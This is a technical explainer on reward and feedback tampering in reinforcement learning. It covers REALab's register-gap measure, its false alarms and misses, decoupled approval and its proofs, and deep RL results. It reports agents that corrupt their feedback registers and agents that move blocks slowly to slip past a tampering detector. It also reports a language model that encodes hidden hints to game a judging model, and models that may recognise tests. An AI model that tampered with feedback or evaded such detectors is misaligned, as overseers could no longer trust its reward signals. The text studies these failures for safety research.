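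Episode length also affects the percentage, because a single large gap is enough to mark an episode. If accidents independently push the gap above 10.0 on one step in a thousand, the rule marks about 10 percent of 100-step episodes and 63 percent of 1,000-step episodes. In Unlock Door, the episode ends when the agent succeeds, so an agent that succeeds early has less time to bump into the blocks, and incompetence alone can raise the rate. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports the same difficulty with a different criterion, more than one press of a reset action per episode, which agents easily meet in long, failing episodes.

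An experimenter can avoid most of these losses by publishing the distribution of gaps alongside the percentage. The simulator already produces the numbers.

### Reading the gap beside the true return and a baseline

Kumar and colleagues propose using the discrepancy to compare agent designs, and they interpret it alongside the agent's true return and the behaviour of a baseline agent.

The true return is necessary because an agent can keep its feedback free of errors by doing nothing. An avatar that stands in a corner for the whole episode has a gap of zero and collects no apples. The true return also reflects how much harm a gap does, which depends on how the agent uses its feedback. Uesato and colleagues found that random actions could often cause a constant error in the register for an entire episode. For an agent that learns from approval, this error adds noise but shifts every action's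 score by the same amount, so the comparison between actions is unaffected. For an agent that learns by imitation, the register holds the demonstrator's action as a whole number, so an error of 1 makes the agent learn a different action from the one demonstrated.

The baseline is needed because even random actions can disturb the register. An agent with no incentive to move the blocks will still sometimes collide with them while chasing apples. To estimate how often this happens, Uesato and colleagues use an agent that receives the true rewards directly, as in an ordinary simulator, and so gains nothing by moving the blocks. Shah describes another agent's tampering as accidental if it occurs to the same extent as in a policy trained on uncorrupted feedback.

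Suppose two agents in different worlds each produce large gaps in 20 percent of episodes. If the baseline agent in the first world produces them in 18 percent, the first agent's rate is close to what the task produces anyway. If the baseline agent in the second world produces them in 2 percent, the other 18 percentage points need another explanation. An incentive to tamper is the most likely explanation, but the second agent and its baseline may also differ in skill or in the routes they take. Measuring gaps can also miss interference that never touches the register.

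The two papers have the same six authors but differ on whether a single disturbed episode can count as tampering. Uesato and colleagues call it tampering once the gap passes 10.0. In their glossary, Kumar and colleagues use the word only for agents in aggregate and in comparison with baseline agents. This stricter usage fits the measurement better, because under the looser one the baseline agent tampers whenever it accidentally bumps into a block, although it has nothing to gain.

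## When the register measure misleads

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish an agent that actively tampers with its feedback from one that fails to keep the feedback mechanism working. An avatar might push a block to raise its score, or it might walk into the block on the way to an apple. The register would read 7 instead of 3 in both cases, so the experimenter can measure only the amount and kind of corruption a policy causes.

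*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) offers a partial answer by defining intent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would have served it at least as well had the outcome been certain. Suppose an agent that learns from the register passes up an apple worth 1 to push the base block, which raises its reading by 4. If the reading were going to be 4 too high whatever the agent did, it would do better to take the apple, so it intended the disturbance. A baseline agent that receives its true reward directly might knock the same block while collecting the apple. Its best action would be the same if the disturbance were certain, so the disturbance is a side effect.

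This test requires knowing what the agent expects its actions to cause. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) likewise makes intention depend on the agent's own causal model, which nobody can read directly from a neural network's weights. For language models, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes changing what the model believes about its reward and measuring how its behaviour shifts. REALab provides only a record of disturbances, which can give both false positives and false negatives about an agent's incentives.

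### Disturbances that need no incentive

The register measure can raise a false alarm when corruption affects feedback that the agent does not need. Suppose a design has one register for the reward and another for the time remaining, and the learning algorithm ignores the time. On its way to the apples, the avatar kicks the time register and shifts its reading by 20. The gap exceeds the threshold of 10.0 in every episode, yet the agent learns the task as well as before and earns the same return. Measuring only the registers that the learner uses would prevent this false alarm. A similar one could still occur in a state where every action is equally good, because the agent does not need feedback about that state even though it comes through the reward register.

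A constant offset can also be harmless. Suppose the true approval is 0.3 for moving forward, 0.1 for turning left and −0.4 for turning right, and an earlier collision has moved the base block by 12 units. The register now gives 12.3, 12.1 and 11.6. Every reading is far over the threshold, but the differences between the actions have not changed, so moving forward still scores highest. The offset is harmless only while it is the same whatever the agent does next. If turning left would push the block one unit further, its score would be 13.1 and it would look like the best action.

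Random exploration produces false alarms too. An agent that acts at random on 5 percent of steps makes about 10 random moves in a 200-step episode. If one in a hundred of those moves knocks a block far enough, the threshold marks about 10 percent of episodes, and that rate might drop to zero once exploration stops. Some agents cannot stop exploring without changing their policy, because the trained policy itself assigns probabilities to actions. Counting presses of a reset action has the same weakness. In the 640-step task used in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026), an agent choosing evenly among its seven actions would press reset about 91 times per episode.

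The environment can disturb a register even when the agent does nothing to it. If the floor slopes and the base block slides 0.05 units per step, the gap passes the threshold of 10 soon after step 200, even if the avatar stands still. An agent still working on the task by then exceeds the threshold without touching the block, while one that finishes in 150 steps does not. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) found a similar problem in software, with a few unexplained score mismatches in control runs where the agent changed nothing.

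If an agent could push the sliding block back up the slope but doesn't, that is not evidence of an incentive to tamper. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish having no incentive to change something from having an incentive to preserve it. For human preferences, they often favor having no incentive to change them, since people should be free to change their minds after hearing a good argument.

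The direction of the error helps to separate accidents from incentives. Training rewards an AI for making measurements look good, so *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) deliberately uses a one-sided metric, which counts cases where the measurements look good and the outcome is bad but not the reverse. If 11 percent of episodes contain a large upward error and 11 percent a large downward one, collisions are a plausible explanation. A split of 20 percent upward and 2 percent downward looks more like an incentive. The layout could also produce a lopsided split, for instance if the base block stands against a wall, so the experimenter should calculate the same split for the baseline agent.

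### One offset, different learners

The offset that leaves an approval agent unharmed can mislead an agent that learns from ordinary rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. In Unlock Door, readings that are 4 too high give such an agent a reason to put off the large apple, which ends the episode. Readings that are 4 too low give it a reason to hurry. A small apple three steps off the route is worth 1, but the detour subtracts 12 from the agent's observed reward. The agent does better to head straight for the large apple, and if it skips five small apples on the way, its true return is 10 instead of 15. If every episode had the same length, the offset would change every policy's return by the same amount, so the best policy would stay the best.

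*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) makes the same contrast for a single set of learned scores. Adding a constant to every score does not affect an agent that picks the action with the highest score. If the agent instead treats the scores as rewards to add up over time, the constant can change whether ending the episode gives it a higher total.

Imitation learners can fail at much smaller offsets, because their register holds a code for the demonstrator's action. Suppose 0 means left, 1 forward, 2 right and 3 standing still. The demonstrator goes forward and the feedback provider writes a 1. If the base block has moved one unit away from the offset block, the agent reads a 2 and learns to turn right. The gap is a tenth of the threshold, so the episode counts as clean even though the agent may have misread every demonstration in it.

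Uesato and colleagues saw this failure in two imitation agents. Offline Imitation learns while the demonstrator controls the avatar, whereas DAgger learns while the agent chooses 90 percent of the actions. Both did well when they received the demonstrations directly. When the demonstrations came through registers, DAgger's return fell to roughly half and Offline Imitation's to roughly a quarter. Uesato and colleagues attribute the drop largely to how their registers work.

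An imitation agent could in principle benefit from tampering. If it jammed the register at one value, the demonstrator would appear to repeat a single action, which is easy to copy. Kumar and colleagues consider it unclear whether the learning rule favours this, and they did not observe it. Their imitation agent collected apples and ignored the registers. Bad data therefore explains the poor returns better than a tampering incentive does, and a different encoding might fix them. For example, the designer could space the action codes ten units apart and round each reading to the nearest code, so that offsets below 5 would do no damage.

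### Interference that leaves no gap

Tampering can also happen before the value reaches the feedback register. In the standard reward agent, a meter writes the current score to a meter register. The feedback provider reads it, subtracts the previous score and writes the difference to the feedback register. Suppose the score is 5 and the avatar pushes the meter register until it reads 25. The provider writes a reward of 20, and the agent reads 20. The gap between the value written and the value read is zero, although the agent has collected nothing.

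If the meter register has two blocks, the effect of a push depends on which block the avatar moves. If it pushes the offset block, the meter's next write restores the score to 5, and the provider writes −20. If it pushes the base block, the score stays 20 too high and later differences are correct, so the agent keeps its 20 but has to move the block again to gain more.

The 20 even counts as true feedback, because the feedback provider wrote it. Kumar and colleagues' measure works for any register, so an experimenter can catch this case by also comparing what the meter wrote with what the provider read, which would show a gap of 20. The provider also receives the agent's camera view, which depends on where the avatar looks. If the agent misled the provider through that view, the comparison would not help, because a camera view has no written value to compare with.

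Feedback can also be wrong without any interference. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examines the test suites that developers use to reward language models for writing code. Some suites accept the same wrong programs every time. Such a program earns a 1 and the model receives a 1, so there is no gap, even though the program deserves a 0. On tasks with leaky tests, the share of false positives in training was 43.8 percentage points higher than on clean tasks. Kumar and colleagues deliberately excluded gaming from their measure, so a clean register does not show that the feedback is trustworthy. To find gaming, an experimenter has to compare the feedback with an independent judgement of the task, such as the true return or a much larger set of tests.

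The threshold also misses lasting gaps just below 10.0. An agent has no particular reason to stop just short of the threshold unless designers use the measure as a penalty in training. Similarly, when Uesato and colleagues trained an agent against a neural network that detected tampering, the agent learned to move each block a little at a time, which often escaped detection.

### Agents that leave the register alone

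Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that are easy to confuse when counting disturbances. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is revealed if the learner would acquire the behaviour at above-chance levels given enough capacity and training. It is pursued if the learner behaves that way. The register measure records only pursuit, so it can miss a revealed incentive that the learner fails to pursue because of limited capacity, too little training or bad luck.

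In REALab, an agent can solve the tasks without discovering that the registers exist or that it can move them. Kumar and colleagues had to adjust the difficulty of tampering by changing the distance between the registers and the apples, and when the registers were too far away, the agents did not explore enough to learn about them. Uesato and colleagues trained most agents for about 100 million steps, which would be 100,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. If an untrained agent makes a profitable push by chance once in a million episodes, there is only about a 10 percent chance that it will do so at all during training. If the experimenter moves the registers so that it happens once in a thousand episodes, the agent will have about a hundred chances to learn from it. Tampering rates therefore depend partly on where the registers are placed, and rates from different layouts are not comparable.

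Lack of skill can also hide an incentive to tamper. Suppose tampering takes four movements in a row, raises the observed reward by 10 if all four succeed, and means giving up an apple worth 1. An agent that gets each movement right half the time succeeds in 6 percent of attempts, for an expected gain of about 0.6, so its learning algorithm would favour the apple. The same algorithm would favour tampering in an agent that gets each movement right 90 percent of the time, because that agent succeeds in 66 percent of attempts, for an expected gain of about 6.6. Finding no tampering in a weak agent is therefore poor evidence about a stronger agent trained in the same way.

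Experimenters can check for both problems with a positive control, an agent they expect to tamper. The standard reward agent is a natural choice. If it doesn't change the register in a given layout, then the fact that other agents don't change it there is weak evidence that they have no incentive to tamper.

### Crossing corruption with true return

Reading corruption and true return together, each against the baseline agent, gives four cases.

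| | True return close to the baseline's | True return well below the baseline's |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption well above the baseline's | Harmless disturbance, or tampering that costs the agent little of the task | Tampering in place of the task, or accidental corruption that spoiled learning |
| Corruption close to the baseline's | No sign of an incentive, though the agent may not have found or mastered the register | Lack of skill, gamed feedback or corrupted inputs |

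High corruption with a low return is the clearest warning of tampering. Kumar and colleagues' standard reward agent showed this combination when it went directly to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An imitation agent with a badly encoded register could produce the same result by accident. Training history can help distinguish the two, because an agent that is learning to tamper should disturb the register more and more often, mostly in the direction that raises its reward, and there is no reason to expect that pattern from accidents.

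High corruption with a high return is harder to interpret. Kumar and colleagues describe an agent trained on value advice, which is similar to approval, that mostly gathered apples as intended. When going for an apple took it right beside a register, it picked the register up and carried it to raise its feedback. In the table, this agent looks the same as one that bumps into blocks while gathering apples. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could retrain the agent with the register mirrored, so that movements that used to raise the reading now lower it. A clumsy agent should disturb the blocks much as before, while an agent that follows its feedback should push them the other way.

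When an agent has low corruption and a low true return, the observed return helps explain why. If the observed return is also low, the agent probably never learned the task. If it is high, the agent is probably gaming inaccurate feedback or corrupting the inputs. Designers want low corruption with a high true return, but that result is ambiguous without a positive control. Even with one, it remains ambiguous if a more capable agent might behave differently.

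All four readings depend on the baseline, which should ideally differ from the agent under test in only one respect. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) does this for language models by training one model on a flawed reward and a control model on the true reward, so that differences between them can be traced to the reward. Uesato and colleagues' baseline is a Q-learning agent (one that learns a value for each action) that closely matches their standard reward agent apart from its secure feedback. Their approval agents based on policy gradients also differ from this baseline in learning algorithm, type of feedback and planning horizon, so a closer match would be the same approval agent with secure feedback.

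The phrase "well above the baseline" also needs a defined margin. The baseline agent crossed the threshold in 6 percent of Unlock Door episodes, and rates for most agents varied by up to 3 percentage points between training runs, so a rate of 8 percent would mean little. An agent that does nothing is a useful second baseline because it shows how much the environment alone disturbs the register.

### What a pass or a fail is worth

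Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test" for tampering, borrowing the software engineering term for a small automatic check of one component. If an agent design fails, they would be extremely wary of using it in the real world, but a design that passes may still fail there. They argue that tampering should be no harder to avoid in REALab than in reality, because movable blocks allow fewer kinds of interference than a human supervisor does and are less entangled with the task. They acknowledge that this judgement is subjective. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) similarly describes its own small test worlds as minimal safety checks.

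A fail is stronger evidence than a pass. Suppose half of all candidate designs have a tampering incentive, 60 percent of those fail the test, and 5 percent of the others fail through a false alarm. A fail then raises the probability of an incentive from 50 to 92 percent, while a pass lowers it only to 30 percent. If the registers are so far away that only 10 percent of the designs with an incentive fail, a fail raises the probability only to 67 percent, and a pass is almost uninformative because it lowers the probability to just 49 percent.

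The 5 percent matters because Kumar and colleagues mainly discuss the unit test's misses. A fail is informative only after the experimenter has ruled out false alarms, so corruption should count as a fail only if a well-matched baseline does not explain it. For example, the imitation agents' low returns would be a poor reason to reject imitation learning, because the encoding probably caused them.

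Krueger and colleagues provide some evidence for the asymmetry from a related problem, in which a learner improves its score by changing its own future data. Algorithms that failed very simple tests for this behavior also shifted users' interests more in a simulated recommendation system. Passing the tests was a less reliable guide, because one remedy worked in them but not in the recommendation system. That remedy rotates learners among copies of the environment so that none benefits from its earlier influence.

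A design could pass in REALab and still be vulnerable to kinds of tampering that REALab does not model. Tampering with a two-block register, for instance, cannot permanently raise the feedback for one particular action. An algorithm protected only against constant shifts might therefore pass, then fail with a user who had grown fond of one of the assistant's bad habits. Agents in REALab also cannot alter their own code. Outside a simulator, someone has to obtain the true value before using it for comparison. Kumar and colleagues imagine an AI trading firm whose books show $1 million in assets that would sell for $10. Regular sales would expose the error, but the firm does not make them because they cost too much.

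An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Leike and colleagues warned in 2017 that a capable agent could cheat on tests, as some diesel cars did when they detected an emissions check. REALab's agents are unlikely to do this because they learn in the same world where the experimenters measure them, but language models may already know the standard tests. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reused the 2017 gridworlds and left the goals, rewards and safety properties out of its prompts, so that models would not just imitate safe behaviour in a setting they recognised.

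Further testing cannot fully close these gaps, because a future agent may be able to do things that no tested agent could. Uesato and colleagues want proofs about the learning algorithm itself for this reason, since such proofs could explain why an agent would avoid tampering even as it becomes more capable.

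## Deriving the incentive from the learning algorithm

A proof about a learning algorithm must first establish what the algorithm favours, a step that is missing from derivations that assume an objective. Uesato and colleagues start from the algorithm's code and treat learning as a random process that produces one policy after another, because it is often hard to tell from the code which function, if any, an algorithm optimises. For example, a modern system may weight some experiences more than others, combine several loss functions, or run one optimiser on top of another that has a different target.

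### Where training ends and where it heads next

Uesato and colleagues define two kinds of incentive. Convergence incentives concern the policy that training eventually reaches. If π_t is the policy after t updates, the algorithm incentivises a policy π when

lim (t → ∞) π_t = π

with probability 1. The incentive is aligned if π is approval-optimal, meaning that in every state it chooses an action with the highest true approval.

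Update incentives concern the direction of the next step. Let θ_t stand for the policy's adjustable parameters at time t, such as the weights of a neural network. Let R(θ) be the average true approval, in a given state, of actions drawn from the policy with parameters θ. The next update depends partly on chance, so let θ̄_{t+1} be the average of the parameters it could produce. The update incentive is aligned if

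R(θ̄_{t+1}) ≥ R(θ_t)

for every state and every time. In words, the average update never lowers true approval, even though the algorithm receives only observed approval.

An algorithm could satisfy either condition without the other. It might tamper for a long time before reaching the right policy, or move toward that policy on average but stall before reaching it. Neither definition refers to the agent's motives, so Turner's argument that trained agents need not pursue reward applies less here. If the average update makes tampering more likely, training will tend to produce tampering whatever those motives are. However, the definition of convergence incentives sets aside exploration, and an agent that never tries tampering will not learn to tamper.

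### Why corruption needs a restriction

The 2017 theorem on worst-case regret shows that no algorithm could have aligned incentives if corruption could take any form. Its proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image.

The household robot receives full reward both for baking cakes and for standing in the shower. Two worlds could produce these rewards. In the first, the true reward is 1 for baking and 0 for showering, but the water makes the robot observe a 1 for showering too. In the second, the true reward is 1 for showering and 0 for baking, but something in the kitchen makes the robot observe a 1 for baking. The robot observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. If it bakes for 70 of 100 steps and showers for the other 30, its true return is 70 in the first world and 30 in the second. The two returns always add up to 100, so in at least one world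 the robot falls short of the best policy by 50 or more, out of a possible 100.

Everitt and colleagues responded in 2017 by limiting how many states could be corrupt. They did not limit the size of the error, because a corrupt state can combine a very high observed reward with a true reward of zero. Limiting the number of corrupt states was not enough by itself. Even an agent that treated its observed reward only as evidence about the true reward could do almost as badly as possible, because it could learn about a state's reward only by being in that state. For example, if the shower corrupts the sensor, the robot cannot check the reward for showering from any other state.

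Their remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, lets the agent learn about one state's reward while it is in another state. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen how valuable showering is. Everitt and colleagues proved that a suitable agent's average regret goes to zero if at most q states are corrupt and every state's reward can be observed either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q states. With one corrupt state, observing each reward from three states is enough, because at least two of them will give the true value.

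Uesato and colleagues restrict the form of the corruption and let it occur in any number of states. They assume additive query-independent corruption:

c(s, k, d) = d + c_s

Here s is the state in which the agent receives the feedback, k is the query, d is the true feedback, and c_s is a constant for that state. The constant can be as large as the environment allows, but it has to be the same whichever action the agent asks about. For example, a button that adds 10 to every score satisfies the assumption, but one that replaces every score with 10 does not.

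Research on robust Q-learning uses a different model of corruption. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) assumes that an adversary can change a limited portion of the rewards arbitrarily. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) also lets the adversary falsify the states the agent observes. Limiting the portion is reasonable for an outside attacker or a faulty sensor, but an agent that has learned to tamper may corrupt its feedback at almost every step.

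### Asking about one action while taking another

Ordinary approval learning has a tampering incentive even when corruption is additive, as the single-decision calculation showed. The agent asks about the action it has just taken, so if that action presses the button, the inflated score counts in favour of pressing it. Decoupled approval breaks this link by sampling the action to take and the action to ask about separately. One step of the policy gradient version runs as follows.

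1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws an action a from its current policy, and independently draws a query k from the same policy.
3. It takes action a, which leads to a new state s′.
4. It receives the observed approval of the query, δ(s, k) + c_s′.
5. It changes its parameters to make k more likely, in proportion to the observed approval.

The change in step 5 is the learning rate times

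(δ(s, k) + c_s′) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in parameter space that most increases the log-probability of k. If the query were always the action taken, this would be ordinary approval learning.

The corruption c_s′ depends on the action a, and the direction depends on the query k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the average of their product is the product of their averages:

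average update = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last factor is zero. Multiplying ∇ log π(k | s) by the probability of k gives the gradient of that probability. The probabilities of all the queries always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to 0. So the corruption term disappears, and the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered.

A supervisor could get the same protection by scoring each proposal before the assistant acts, but decoupled approval lets the supervisor score proposals later. The supervisor also does not need to recognise tampering, because the proof does not require the approval function to penalise it.

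### A world with two actions

In Uesato and colleagues' smallest example, the agent has two actions. The desired action deserves an approval of 1 and leads to a state with no corruption. The corrupting action deserves an approval of 0 and leads to a state that adds 10 to all feedback. An ordinary approval learner observes 1 for the desired action and 10 for the corrupting one, so it learns to tamper.

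Suppose a decoupled agent currently chooses each action half the time, and a single parameter controls its policy. Each update then equals half the observed approval. It pushes towards the corrupting action if the query was about that action, and away from it otherwise.

| Action taken | Action queried | Observed approval | Push towards the corrupting action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desired | Desired | 1 | −0.5 |
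| Desired | Corrupting | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupting | Desired | 11 | −5.5 |
| Corrupting | Corrupting | 10 | +5 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average push is −0.25, away from tampering. It would be the same without any corruption. In ordinary approval learning, only the first and last rows can occur, and the average push is +2.25.

The corruption still adds noise. With the policy held fixed, the agent needs about 220 updates before the average push is as large as its standard error. If the corrupting state added 1,000 instead of 10, the agent would need about 2 million updates. The proof concerns averages, so an agent that learns from little data could still drift towards tampering by chance.

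Uesato and colleagues prove that the update incentive is aligned when the policy is a mixture of two fixed policies, as it is here. For a neural network, they can show only that the average update matches the one for uncorrupted feedback. Training could still get stuck at a poor policy, as it could without corruption.

### When the policy itself links action and query

Q-learning needs one more change. It keeps an estimate of each action's value, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and after each step moves one estimate part way towards the feedback. In the decoupled version, the agent draws the query separately from the action and updates the estimate for the query. At any moment the expected corruption is the same for both queries, so the desired action has the higher expected feedback. But when Uesato and colleagues ran this version on the two-action example, its estimates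 favoured the corrupting action on almost every step.

They attribute this to confounding, in which a common cause makes two things vary together although neither affects the other. Here the common cause is the policy, which changes during training. When the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent usually takes that action and usually asks about it too, so over training as a whole, queries about the corrupting action tend to coincide with corrupted feedback.

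A simplified version shows how the agent gets trapped. Suppose the agent keeps one estimate per action, chooses at random on 10 percent of steps, and moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards each new piece of feedback. While the policy favours the corrupting action, the agent takes it 95 percent of the time, so the average corruption is 9.5. The estimate for the corrupting action settles near 9.5, and the estimate for the desired action rises slowly towards 10.5.

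When the desired action's estimate passes 9.5, the policy switches to it. The agent now usually takes the desired action and asks about it, so it receives an uncorrupted 1, and the estimate drops to about 8.7. The corrupting action's estimate is still near 9.5, because the agent has not asked about it, so the policy switches back. The agent must then ask about the desired action about six more times before that action's estimate is the higher one again. It does so only about once every 20 steps, so it spends roughly 120 steps tampering for every step or so that it favours the desired action.

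Importance weighting corrects this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query. With a base step of 1 percent, a query the agent makes 5 percent of the time moves its estimate 20 percent of the way to the feedback, while one it makes 95 percent of the time moves its estimate only about 1 percent. On average, both estimates now move the same fraction of the way to the feedback at every step, and the corruption shifts both equally. Uesato and colleagues prove that the difference between any two estimates then converges to the difference in true approval, so the algorithm has an aligned convergence incentive. The policy gradient version needs no separate correction because the gradient of a logarithm already divides by the probability.

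They ran each algorithm 100 times on the two-action example, starting from random estimates, and counted the runs in which it favoured the desired action on more than 80 percent of steps.

| Algorithm | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Decoupled Q-learning with importance weighting | 98% |
| Decoupled Q-learning without importance weighting | 15% |
| Ordinary approval Q-learning | 0% |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 95% |
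| Ordinary approval policy gradients | 0% |

The 15 percent figure depends on how training starts. When the initial estimates favoured the desired action, the unweighted version often learned it, because the agent rarely tampered and received little corrupted feedback. The ordinary version tampered even from that start. Decoupled policy gradients failed in only a few runs, all with very unfavourable starts, because the agent explored too little to learn anything else.

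The two versions of decoupled Q-learning receive the same feedback function, and in both the queried action has no causal effect on the corruption. An analyst who looked only for a causal path from the query to its own score would have concluded that neither version has an incentive to tamper.

Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 random CFMDPs, each with ten states and four actions, and made the corruption larger than the rewards. An agent trained on uncorrupted rewards supplied the approval. The learner succeeded if its true return exceeded 80 percent of that agent's. Decoupled policy gradients succeeded in all 1,000 CFMDPs and ordinary approval policy gradients in 35 percent. The ordinary version probably succeeded where good actions happened to lead to the corrupted states, or where tampering lowered the true return by less than a fifth. The corruption was additive in every case,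 so the experiment tests how well the algorithm works when that assumption holds, not whether real corruption is additive.

### Actions that praise themselves

Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for self-aggrandising actions, which raise the feedback specifically for queries about themselves. For example, if the assistant opens an addictive game and the user becomes fond of games, the user's score for "open the game" goes up, but the score for "help with the tax return" doesn't change.

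The two-action example shows how much protection remains. Suppose the corrupting action adds 10 to the feedback only when the query is also about that action, and let p be the probability that the agent takes the corrupting action. The average feedback is 10p for queries about the corrupting action and 1 for queries about the desired one. Training therefore discourages tampering if p is below 0.1 and encourages it if p is above 0.1. An agent that starts at 5 percent should tamper less and less, while one that starts at 50 percent should learn to tamper. Ordinary approval learning has no safe range, because the feedback is always 10 for the corrupting action and 1 for the desired one.

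In general, the probability of tampering has to stay below the true approval that tampering sacrifices divided by the corruption it causes. With a corruption of 1,000, the limit in this example would be 0.1 percent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that a weaker guarantee of this kind may be provable if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough. They suspect this guarantee would help explain why decoupled agents tampered less than ordinary approval agents in REALab, where the additive assumption does not strictly hold.

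The proofs also assume accurate approval, which is harder to provide when the agent asks about actions it does not take, because the supervisor has to imagine their effects. A designer might instead let events play out and score the result. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried an approach of this kind, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. They trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model then decided on each loan. They built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision.

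When the approval for a rewrite came from the frozen model's eventual decision, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary. The frozen model responded to the hint, which raised the approval. A proof about corruption does not rule out this kind of gaming. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences. They also think decoupled approval requires stronger assumptions than their own method, which combines myopic optimisation with this kind of approval.

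### A myopic agent that learns to invest

Confounding can also affect an algorithm that receives its feedback intact. Krueger and colleagues tested whether myopic algorithms ignore the future by having an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

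Cooperating always lowers the immediate reward by 0.5 and raises the next reward by 1. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. The designers want a myopic agent, so they intend it to defect. Cooperation corresponds to the assistant making its user easier to please now to get better ratings later.

A simple policy gradient algorithm passed the test, but Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 failed in 10 of 30 runs by cooperating most of the time. The cause resembles the trap in the two-action example. While the agent mostly cooperates, an occasional random defection earns 0.5, so the estimate for defecting rises and the agent switches to it. But each later defection follows another defection and earns −0.5, so the estimate falls and the agent goes back to cooperating. The failures continued in runs of 50,000 steps. The agent always learned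 to defect unless it started with one loss from defecting already recorded and its previous move counted as cooperation.

Adding an outer layer of optimisation could make even the policy gradient agents fail. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although each learner was myopic and selection used only its latest reward, learners in large populations with frequent selection still often came to cooperate. A learner that cooperates now has probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher at selection. A learner that switches to defecting gains 0.5 once, then earns −0.5 and risks replacement.

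A longer time horizon can also cause the same failure. When an outer optimiser maximised the total reward over an interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. In both experiments the reward table and the discount factor stayed the same, and only the added optimiser differed.

In the simulated recommendation system of Krueger and colleagues, population-based training increased how much recommenders changed their users only when the recommenders were more than 60 percent accurate. Among recommenders with low accuracy, those trained with it changed their users less than those trained without it. A trial limited to weak recommenders would therefore have made population-based training look harmless.

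## Experiments with deep reinforcement learning agents in a 3D simulation

A test for tampering needs agents skilled enough to exploit any incentive to tamper, because weak agents can make a risky algorithm look harmless. Uesato and colleagues ran such a test in REALab, training neural networks to steer an avatar around simulated rooms. Their test remains the main direct use of the register measure. They wanted to know whether tampering is a practical problem for deep reinforcement learning, whether decoupled approval prevents it, and how well each algorithm does the intended task.

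### The task and the agents

The main task is Unlock Door, where the avatar does best by collecting the small apples in a large room before opening the door to the large apple. Every agent can reach the register blocks, but the agents learn from different feedback.

The standard agent reads ordinary rewards from the register and maximises their discounted total. It uses R2D2, a deep Q-learning system with a memory for earlier observations. The baseline agent also uses R2D2 but receives the true rewards directly.

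Five agents read approval from the register and choose actions myopically. Two use ordinary approval learning, which scores the action the agent just took. The other three use decoupled approval, which scores an action sampled separately from the one taken, and one of them omits importance weighting. The policy gradient versions use PPO. Two further agents, Offline Imitation and DAgger, copy a demonstrator.

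The approval comes from a neural network instead of a person. Uesato and colleagues first trained the baseline agent, then used its value estimates to score the other agents' actions. These estimates reflect only the true rewards, so the scores include no penalty for tampering.

Most agents trained for 8 hours, or about 100 million steps, with 80 copies of the simulation running in parallel. The standard agents trained for 24 hours. Uesato and colleagues evaluated each agent over 5,000 episodes and averaged the results over two training runs with different random seeds.

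### Results on Unlock Door

| Agent | Feedback used for learning | Episodes with a gap above 10.0 | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Rewards, through the register | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard with tampering detector | Rewards minus a penalty, through the register | 84% | 1.2 |
| Baseline | True rewards, received directly | 6% | 14.8 |
| Baseline with tampering detector | True rewards minus a penalty, received directly | 2% | 14.4 |
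| Approval Q-learning | Approval, through the register | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without importance weighting | Approval, through the register | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | Approval, through the register | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | Approval, through the register | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | Approval, through the register | 6% | 13.7 |
| Offline Imitation | Demonstrations, received directly | 8% | 14.0 |
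| DAgger | Demonstrations, received directly | 8% | 14.0 |

The standard agent's rate is 72 percentage points above the baseline. Its true return of 1.0 equals one small apple per episode, or the large apple in one episode out of ten. The baseline agent uses the same learning system in the same room and earns almost 15 times as much, so the task was not too hard. The best explanation is that the standard agent tampers instead of doing the task.

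Ordinary approval learning lowers the rate substantially, to 26 percent with Q-learning and 18 percent with policy gradients, but these rates are still 20 and 12 percentage points above the baseline. The approval-learning agents differ from the standard agent in both their feedback and their planning horizon, so the table does not show how much each difference contributes.

The cleanest comparison is between ordinary and decoupled approval, because the two versions of each algorithm differ mainly in which action the agent asks about. Decoupling lowers the tampering rate from 26 to 12 percent for Q-learning and from 18 to 6 percent for policy gradients. The ordinary approval agents also serve as a positive control. They learned to tamper with the same registers and training time, so the low rate for decoupled policy gradients probably doesn't mean that the registers were too hard to find or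 move.

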